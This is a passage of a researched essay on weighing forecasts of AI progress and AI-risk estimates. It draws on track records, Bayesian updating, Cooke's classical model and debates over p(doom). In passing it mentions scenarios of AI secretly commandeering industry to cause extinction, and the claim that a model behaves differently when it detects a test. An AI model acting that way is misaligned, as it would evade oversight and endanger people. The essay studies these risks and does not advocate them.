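| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents: 40% | 40.7% |
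| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in a programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that other models had together already solved three. The improvement was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though the forecast was still far too low.

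The forecasts for long software tasks are about the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR, which is how long the tasks would take a human expert. When the panel's eighth survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. The superforecasters weren't more cautious than the experts on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that, over nine months, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters had underestimated AI more in 2022, and they seem to have learned more from that mistake.

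AI researchers seem to have made the largest error in the table. At the end of 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences was that AI wouldn't solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had forecast a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect such progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, dismissed Schmidt's prediction as "pure fantasy".

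Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores rise on hard tests. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the same amount of progress later takes a model from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Extrapolating in a straight line from a low score therefore tends to underestimate progress.

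This evidence is useful, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Todd is a member of LEAP with a public position to defend, the groups didn't all answer the same questions, and 18 months of one boom can't show who will forecast well when progress slows. He also admits that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

His favourable view of company leaders also depends on how he counts near misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions with known results, only one of which came true. Three of the four failures were predictions for 2025 by the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Under hit-or-miss grading, a prediction that comes true a few months late counts as a failure. The list is made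 up of the most widely publicised predictions, though, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general.

AI forecasters may not always have underestimated the pace of progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. AI researchers' record also seems to vary. A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* noted that researchers' earlier predictions had held up acceptably, but that in 2022 they put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months. These mixed results are a reason not to raise every forecast about AI by a fixed amount.

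### People who were worried about the risk

The survey of 421 people is particularly relevant to estimates of danger because three-quarters of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals and reports that half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

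Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most tests of ability, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath and a set of open-ended machine learning problems. The best score on a test of fixing software bugs was 81%, against a forecast of 88%, and the best score on cybersecurity problems was 82%, against a forecast of 62%. So the forecasters didn't generally overestimate AI's abilities. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so this one year of results gives little reason to favor either group.

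The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. They predicted annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading companies, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to cause a surge of public concern.

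Marcus takes a much harsher view in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quoting the writer Casey Mock's claim that the predictions of people alarmed about AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". That claim is hard to reconcile with the survey's results on AI's abilities. Mock also complains, more specifically, that alarmed forecasters expect politicians and the public to behave predictably. The error about public concern fits this complaint, which matters because many risk estimates depend on whether people respond to early accidents.

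### Forecasting capability and forecasting harm

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within about five years. Computers did become good at it, but hospitals kept their radiologists. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to order more scans, and that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his prediction on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. Hinton was an expert on the software, but his mistake was about hospitals, where he was an outsider.

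Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people were right to predict rapid improvement, but that the transformed world some predicted hasn't arrived yet. Todd agrees that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or economic output, and says that most forecasters, himself included, expected this. A reader who knows only that forecasters underestimated AI could easily assume that they also underestimated its economic effects.

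Harm is further still from a test score. The survey of 421 people came closest to measuring it when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is

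(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than saying 50% each time. The large error was about weapons. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but the rating also went up if a model could give substantial help to people with only basic training. Even this is a company's judgement of what its models could help someone do. It isn't a count of attacks.

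An author who underestimated AI's abilities should therefore reconsider how soon dangerous systems might exist, but this doesn't automatically mean that the author underestimated the danger by as much. Take the earlier example of a forecaster whose overall estimate is 2%, from a 25% chance of rapid progress and a risk of 5% with it and 1% without. After seeing the recent results, the forecaster raises the chance of rapid progress to 75%:

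0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4%

The estimate doubles, but even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 5%. To reach 20%, the forecaster would also have to change their mind about what happens once such systems exist. An estimate that already assumes rapid progress, like the imaginary physicist's, needn't change for this reason.

Faster progress can still affect the 5%, because it leaves governments and companies less time to prepare and may undermine an author's reason for feeling safe. Somebody who thought the risk was low because language models would never reason well has lost the main support for that belief. But a mathematics score is no evidence about governments, so it doesn't weaken an estimate that was low because somebody expected governments to restrict dangerous systems.

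Authors who predicted rapid progress and a high risk deserve credit for the prediction about progress. The lack of a catastrophe so far counts against them only if they expected systems like today's to cause one. Many worry instead about future systems that could overpower people, and a few years without a catastrophe from weaker systems are little evidence for or against their view.

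## Calculating how much a track record should change confidence

An author who forecast AI's recent progress well deserves more trust, and a famous prize may be worth something too. How much either should raise confidence depends on how much more common it is among people who are reliable on AI risk than among people who aren't. If unreliable people have such a record almost as often as reliable people do, it should make little difference, however impressive it sounds.

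### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this into arithmetic. Call authors reliable on AI risk if their probabilities are about as good as the available evidence allows. Let *R* mean that an author is reliable, and let *E* be something the assessor has learned about that author. Then

*P*(*R* | *E*) / *P*(not *R* | *E*) = [*P*(*R*) / *P*(not *R*)] × [*P*(*E* | *R*) / *P*(*E* | not *R*)]

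The left-hand side is the odds that the author is reliable once the assessor knows *E*. The right-hand side is the odds before learning *E*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of *E* if the author is reliable divided by its probability if the author isn't. A probability of *p* equals odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), and odds of *o* equal a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

Suppose the assessor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the Nobel-winning physicist is reliable on AI risk, which gives odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose 6 in every 10,000 physicists who are reliable on AI risk have won a major prize, compared with 5 in every 10,000 who are unreliable. The likelihood ratio is 6 / 5 = 1.2, so the odds rise to about 0.51, a probability of 34%. The prize's rarity doesn't affect the result, because the update depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

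The assessor then learns that the physicist has a good scored record on AI questions. If 60% of reliable authors and only 15% of unreliable ones would do that well, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds that the physicist is reliable rise to 2.06, a probability of 67%. Without the prize, the probability would have been 63%.

These ratios are invented, so the table shows how changing them affects the chance that the physicist is reliable, starting from 30% each time.

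| Ratio for the scored record | Prize ratio 1 | Prize ratio 1.2 | Prize ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (a bad record) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 1 (no record) | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| 2 | 46% | 51% | 63% |
| 4 | 63% | 67% | 77% |
| 10 | 81% | 84% | 90% |

The starting point matters as much as the ratios. With ratios of 1.2 and 4, an assessor who starts at 10% ends at 35%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 83%. An assessor who has already raised the starting figure because the physicist is eminent shouldn't count the prize again.

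The 67% is the chance that the physicist is reliable, not the chance of a catastrophe or the chance that the physicist's 20% estimate is right.

### Getting a ratio from a list of forecasts

Suppose reliable authors would get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions about AI right, and unreliable authors would get 60% right. Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or 4/3, and each wrong answer has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.4, or 1/2. For an author who gets eight out of ten right, the ratio is

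(4/3)^8 × (1/2)^2 ≈ 2.5

Nine correct answers would give a likelihood ratio of 6.7, but seven would give only 0.94. A 70% success rate on these questions is therefore no evidence of reliability, because an unreliable author would be about as likely to achieve it. If the questions were so easy that both kinds of author got 95% of them right, even a perfect score would not help distinguish them.

Ten correct answers out of ten would give a ratio of about 18 if the questions were independent. But if all ten depended on whether language models would keep improving, as the tournament's four AI questions did, they would in effect count as one correct answer, and the ratio would be closer to 4/3.

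### Regression towards the average

A likelihood ratio treats reliability as all or nothing. Skill comes in degrees, and statisticians have a simple formula for how much of it to expect in a new field:

expected skill in the new field = *ρ* × skill in the old field

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two skills across some group of people, such as scientists. The formula measures both skills in standard deviations above that group's average, and it assumes that the relationship is a straight line. For someone two standard deviations above average in the old field, which is better than about 98% of the group, it gives these results:

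| Correlation between the fields | Expected skill in the new field | Chance of being above average there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 88% |

The last column also assumes that both skills follow a bell curve. If the correlation were 0.1, even a physicist four standard deviations above average at physics would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average at judging AI risk.

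Nobody has measured the correlation between skill at physics and skill at judging AI risk, but there are measurements for more closely related skills. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used volunteers' earlier results in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to predict how well 202 of them would do on 64 later questions. The correlation was 0.28 using a simple average of past accuracy, and 0.41 after adjusting for how hard the questions were and how early people had answered. A forecaster two standard deviations above average on the earlier questions should therefore be only about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations above average on the later ones, even though both sets came from the same tournament. Some of this drop is due to luck, since 64 questions don't measure anyone's skill perfectly.

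Intelligence correlated with accuracy in the tournament at only about 0.2. If a science prize is mainly evidence of high intelligence, it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge combined, but few outside researchers have published 20 scorable AI forecasts.

Researchers from outside AI could take a forecasting test instead. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter article, describes a short one that Himmelstein developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Scores on this test predict more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere, a correlation of nearly 0.8. They predict forecasting performance far better than any prize does, but they can't show that somebody understands AI.

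### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and scientists have long had to rely on experts' estimates of things they couldn't measure, such as how a nuclear accident would unfold. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, known as the classical model, for deciding which of those experts to trust. Scientists have used it to forecast the behaviour of a volcano on Montserrat and the loss of polar ice.

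Before answering the questions that matter, the experts answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and over many questions the true value should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

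Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the scoring works. If *N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell into a bin and *p* is the share that should have, the mismatch is

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), summed over the four bins

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Here is what it gives for three imaginary experts who each answer 20 questions:

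| Expert | True values in each bin | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

Calibration isn't enough, because an expert could do well with ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to

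calibration × informativeness

and falls to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles the informativeness score. That can't rescue the very overconfident expert, whose calibration score is more than 4,000 times lower than the slightly overconfident one's.

Many experts are very overconfident. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges as answers to test questions from their own fields. For about three-quarters of the experts, a standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their ranges were accurate, at the 5% level.

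### Whether the scores predict anything

People who do well on one set of questions may simply have been lucky, so their weights should be checked on questions that weren't used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination of experts did better than a plain average in 26 of 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues repeated the exercise with 49 studies, it did better in 42.

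Most of the gain was in informativeness. On the held-back questions, the weighted combination gave much narrower ranges than the plain average, but its average calibration score was slightly worse (0.43 versus 0.54).

Earlier checks by other researchers gave mixed results. One found that weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two researchers found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke object that these checks removed one question at a time, which is unfair to weighting. If two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and it lands heads and tails equally often, they deserve equal weight. But removing one tails gives the expert who said 80% four times the weight of the other, so the combination gives the missing tails only a 32% chance. The objection seems right, although Cooke was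 judging his own method. The data are public, so others can check.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are consistently better than others or only score differently by chance. For each study, they randomly shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences were only chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have landed in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts were therefore consistently better at answering the test questions, though Cooke and colleagues warn that this advantage might not extend to the questions the study was meant to answer.

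### Choosing test questions for AI risk

Analysts reduce this danger by choosing test questions that closely resemble the real ones. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts estimated how prices would change under different versions of Brexit, and their test questions were about past changes in food prices.

No test question closely resembles human extinction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking AI-risk estimates against known outcomes as a major unsolved problem, and adds that very few people know both AI and the relevant kind of danger. For now, researchers use test questions mostly as practice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving experts simple calibration exercises before asking them how much language models would help an attacker.

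An assessor can still test parts of an estimate. Predictions of benchmark scores are a good test of claims about when AI will match the best humans. For claims about whether governments would respond in time, better tests are predictions of how many countries will restrict an AI release next year, or how long a company will take to report a serious accident. If the physicist's benchmark forecasts give a likelihood ratio of 4, the assessor should apply it in full only to the part of the estimate about capabilities, and use a ratio much closer to 1 for the parts about politics and weapons.

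The number of questions matters too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, and that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. Ten are still enough to expose gross overconfidence, because if someone's 90% ranges are accurate, the chance that at least six out of ten miss is about 1 in 7,000.

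That figure also assumes that the questions are independent. Calleo examined three social-science studies and estimated that their 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, because many concerned the same quantity in different regions or periods. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones. An author with a hundred correct predictions about AI benchmarks may therefore have shown much less skill than a hundred independent predictions would show. Correlated questions can also make good forecasters look poorly calibrated, because one surprise can affect many answers. In Calleo's simulations, the usual scoring rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

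### Picking one hit from many predictions

Authors and journalists rarely present a complete record. They mention the prediction that came true. Suppose striking predictions come true 30% of the time if an author is reliable and 10% of the time if not. The same hit can mean three very different things, again starting from a 30% chance that the author is reliable:

| What the assessor knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the author is reliable |
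|---|---|---|
| The author made one prediction, and it came true | 3 | 56% |
| The author made 20, and at least one came true | 1.14 | 33% |
| The author made 20, and exactly one came true | 0.025 | 1% |

An unreliable author who makes 20 predictions, each with a 10% chance of being right, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.9^20), so being able to cite one success is almost no evidence of skill. A full record of one success and 19 failures is strong evidence that the author is unreliable. An assessor who sees only the success should look for the author's other predictions before giving any credit.

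A famous correct prediction can even be a sign of poor judgment when the assessor knows nothing else about the forecaster. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, shows this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence predict them less often than people who overreact to a few signs.

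Suppose 90 careful forecasters each have a one-in-ten chance of predicting a particular crash, and 10 alarmists predict a crash every year. When the crash comes, about 9 careful forecasters and all 10 alarmists will have predicted it. Alarmists, who are a tenth of all the forecasters, will therefore make up more than half of those who were right.

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that, in a survey of interest rate and inflation forecasts, the economists who stayed closest to the conventional view were the most accurate overall. Those who had been spectacularly right once or twice gained better reputations, even though they were wrong more often than not. A track record that consists of one bold success should therefore add little confidence in a forecaster. This finding doesn't justify trusting the consensus on AI, which has recently underestimated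 the speed of progress.

Selection can also make sceptics seem more skilled at forecasting than they are. Someone who predicts every year that the latest technological panic will come to nothing will usually be right, but so would almost anyone else who made the same prediction.

### What should raise, lower or not affect confidence

The ratios in this table are rough judgements, and an assessor who knows more about a case should replace them.

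| Evidence about the author | Rough ratio | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A complete, scored record of good forecasts about AI | 2 to 5 | Raises it |
| A good scored record on other subjects | 1.2 to 2 | Raises it a little |
| A public correction that explains the mistake | 1.2 to 1.5 | Recovers part of what the mistake cost |
| A major prize in another field | 1 to 1.2 | Hardly changes it |
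| Citations and academic rank | About 1 | Leaves it alone |
| One famous correct call, picked afterwards | About 1 | Leaves it alone until the rest of the record is known |
| Vague predictions | About 1 | Leaves it alone |
| Failed predictions in a related field | 0.5 to 0.9 | Lowers it a little |
| Several confident forecasts about AI that failed | 0.2 to 0.5 | Lowers it a lot |

Winning a prize can also draw people away from the subject they won it for. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with similarly brilliant mathematicians who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, but afterwards the winners published less. Their move to unfamiliar topics explains about half of the drop, according to NBER's summary of the study. It is therefore unsurprising when a laureate has an opinion on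 a new subject, and the medal is weak evidence of that opinion's quality.

The case against relying on citations and rank comes from *Predicting Experimental Results*. DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a simple online task under 15 different incentives. Highly cited academics and full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the others, although the academics had expected the highly cited ones to do better. Having published on the topic made no difference. Accuracy on one trial question was a better guide to accuracy on the others. Among academics, being 100 points closer on the trial question went with being about 9 points closer on the others, and among students and online workers it went with being about 30 points closer. These gains are small, but they come from a test of only one question.

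A good reputation among colleagues isn't much evidence of accuracy either. For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 experts in health, ecology and biosecurity to rate themselves and one another, then answer factual questions. Their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, even when the colleagues had heard only a one-minute introduction. But none of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, because each of the six workshops had at most 25 people, and in five of them the higher-status experts did slightly better after a group discussion.

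Vague predictions have a likelihood ratio of about 1 because they are about as likely to come true whether or not the author understands the subject. For example, "AI will transform society in ways few expect" would count as correct in almost any future. If an author cites such a prediction as a success, that is a small reason to trust them less.

A forecaster's past failures in a related field should reduce confidence in their current estimate to the extent that they still reason in the same way. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped popularise the fear that AI will cause human extinction and considers that outcome almost certain. In 1999 he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed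 humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The nanotechnology forecast resembles his present view, since both confidently predict doom from a new technology. But he was about 20 when he made it, so it deserves less weight than a recent failure would.

The essay says that its examples are cherry-picked and that a full survey would look better. Selected misses can mislead just as selected hits can, because anyone who has made hundreds of predictions has a few embarrassing ones. Original thinkers may also have more failures than people who stick to safe questions. Their ideas can be well worth reading even when their probabilities deserve no special weight.

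Another complaint in the essay is that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken these mistakes into account. A correction is good evidence if the author explains what went wrong and changes later estimates to match, as Todd did after underestimating AI progress. The support for this is indirect. In the tournament that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, when fewer than 40 questions had resolved, the best single predictor of future accuracy was how many forecasts a person had made, which partly reflected how often they revised their views. The mistake still counts after a correction. If a failed forecast has a ratio of 0.5 and a frank explanation has a ratio of 1.5, they multiply to 0.75, so the assessor should still have less confidence in the author than before.

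## Judging the reasoning when the number cannot be checked

A good record of predicting AI benchmarks is little evidence that someone can predict how governments would respond to an escaped AI system, or how many people it could kill. For those parts of an estimate, the assessor has to examine the author's reasons. But people who need an expert's help often can't tell whether the expert's reasons are good.

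### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that are worth relying on, and no time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice could still have good grounds for trusting one of them more, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

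1. the arguments each expert gives, including criticisms of the other's view
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody can eventually check some claims that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An expert's interests are often easier to find out about than their track record. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An outside researcher with no shares in an AI company has an advantage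 here, although having a book to sell or an institute to fund is also an interest.

Nobody can check an extinction forecast against the outcome in time to use the result, so the arguments behind an AI-risk estimate matter more than those behind an eclipse prediction.

### Following the reasons

If you can see that an argument's premises are true and that they strongly support its conclusion, you don't need to trust the speaker. Goldman doubts that novices can often judge an argument this way, because much of an expert's argument consists of what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge. Some are esoteric because of their jargon, but a statement in plain English can be esoteric too. For example, anyone can understand the claim that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, but few people could find out whether it is true.

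Arguments about AI risk also contain steps that any careful reader can check. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) questions one such step in a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Its two writers have spent much of their careers on environmental risks and say they have no special knowledge of AI. In the study, RAND tried to rule out ways that AI could cause human extinction. It ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough working warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly make vast amounts of potent greenhouse gases. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks why an AI that could secretly commandeer so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

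You can see that this is a fair question without knowing any physics. It may have an answer, since governments watch uranium and plutonium much more closely than ordinary industrial chemicals. If it has none, RAND could have worried too much about greenhouse gases or too little about warheads. So the objection points to a gap in the study, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

### Watching how the two sides answer each other

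A novice who can't judge whether experts' rebuttals are correct can still notice who offers them. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other offers none. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority and thinks it is some evidence that the first expert knows more, because greater knowledge would explain it. The novice can then infer that the first expert is more likely to be right. Both inferences are uncertain, so a one-sided exchange should raise the novice's confidence in that expert only modestly.

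The main objection is that a skilled debater can produce the same pattern. Goldman says he doesn't mean mere debating skill, and he warns that quick, smooth answers may come from good coaching. But a novice who can't judge rebuttals will struggle to tell a real answer from one that only sounds good. A claim made on stage in ten seconds can take a day to check. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in courtrooms. Podcasts and speaking tours also reward a confident manner.

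Written exchanges reduce the problem, because readers can look things up and notice which points got no reply. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker answered with an open letter instead, saying that live debates seemed confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. Alexander agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and admitted he had really wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him squirm.

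Pinker had argued that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise until it reaches omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that AI models' abilities tend to rise together, citing research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in their test scores. He also recalled an argument from 2022, when models failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker had guessed that larger models would keep failing at these problems, but the next generation solved them easily.

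A novice has to take the 80% on trust but can check the trophies in a minute. Alexander clearly wins that point, which is about whether AI will keep improving. It doesn't settle whether very capable systems would try to harm people, or whether they could do so without years of experiments. Writing down which claim each reply answers helps, because the person with the most replies may not have answered the most important claim.

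### The case against using any of the numbers

Even a well-argued p(doom) may deserve no weight in public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reissued in October 2026. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

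A forecaster can use induction, which means counting how often similar events have happened. This requires a suitable reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe has none. Freitas Groff (2023) used a range of reference classes to collect figures for human extinction and for AI capturing humanity's resources. He acknowledged that he had to make several decisions about the data to interpret and combine these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that any choice of reference class rests on the analyst's intuition.

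The forecaster can instead deduce the probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has realised that the man is methodically searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind brain-based models like Cotra's very shaky, and such models don't address whether people would lose control of an AI system.

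They contrast this with asteroid risk, which researchers can estimate using induction and deduction together. Researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. They can also combine data from nuclear weapons tests with a few assumptions from physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy the world's agriculture.

With this much data, people's starting assumptions hardly matter. Suppose one astronomer expects 10 small impacts a year and another expects 1, each as firmly as if they already had a year of observations. If 100 impacts occur over the next 20 years, a standard statistical model gives these new estimates:

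(10 + 100) / (1 + 20) ≈ 5.2 a year, and (1 + 100) / (1 + 20) ≈ 4.8 a year

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same under any reasonable scientific framework. The risk from asteroids is canonical in this sense and the risk from AI isn't, although the essay still supports quantifying uncertainty as generally a good idea.

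Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining kind of estimate, subjective probability, "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ranged from almost zero to 1%. Some participants speculated that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge in such reasoning. Some researchers who study existential risk share part of their concern. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) ends by calling for a more critical use of quantified claims in that field.

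The rest of the argument is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They discuss at length why estimates might be too high, for example because people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low. This one-sided scrutiny may be fair when passing laws, but somebody deciding what to believe has to look for errors in both directions.

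### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Katja Grace, who leads large surveys of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. Grace thinks that when there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better to use than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. She concedes that the forecasts probably aren't very reliable, and that they are often a better reason to do further analysis urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

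People who reject the numbers still seem to have rough estimates of their own. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks predictions vary so much because "we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth.

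Grace's argument establishes that governments have to guess. It doesn't show that anyone is good at guessing, or how to tell who is.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that rough probabilities can still help governments divide their efforts between risks. Suppose the estimated chance of extinction this century is one in a million for asteroids and 1% for AI. Even if the AI estimate is a hundred times too high, the risk from AI is one in 10,000, a hundred times the risk from asteroids. But this method requires a limit on how wrong the AI estimate could be, and sceptics would dispute any limit. It also can't rank two risks whose plausible ranges overlap, as those of AI and engineered pandemics may.

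A government can know which danger is larger and still not know which remedy to pay for. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept quantitative estimates for pandemics. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Nobody has a comparable price for preventing an AI catastrophe. A reader of their earlier essay also pointed out that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything about it, but that there is no clear equivalent for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

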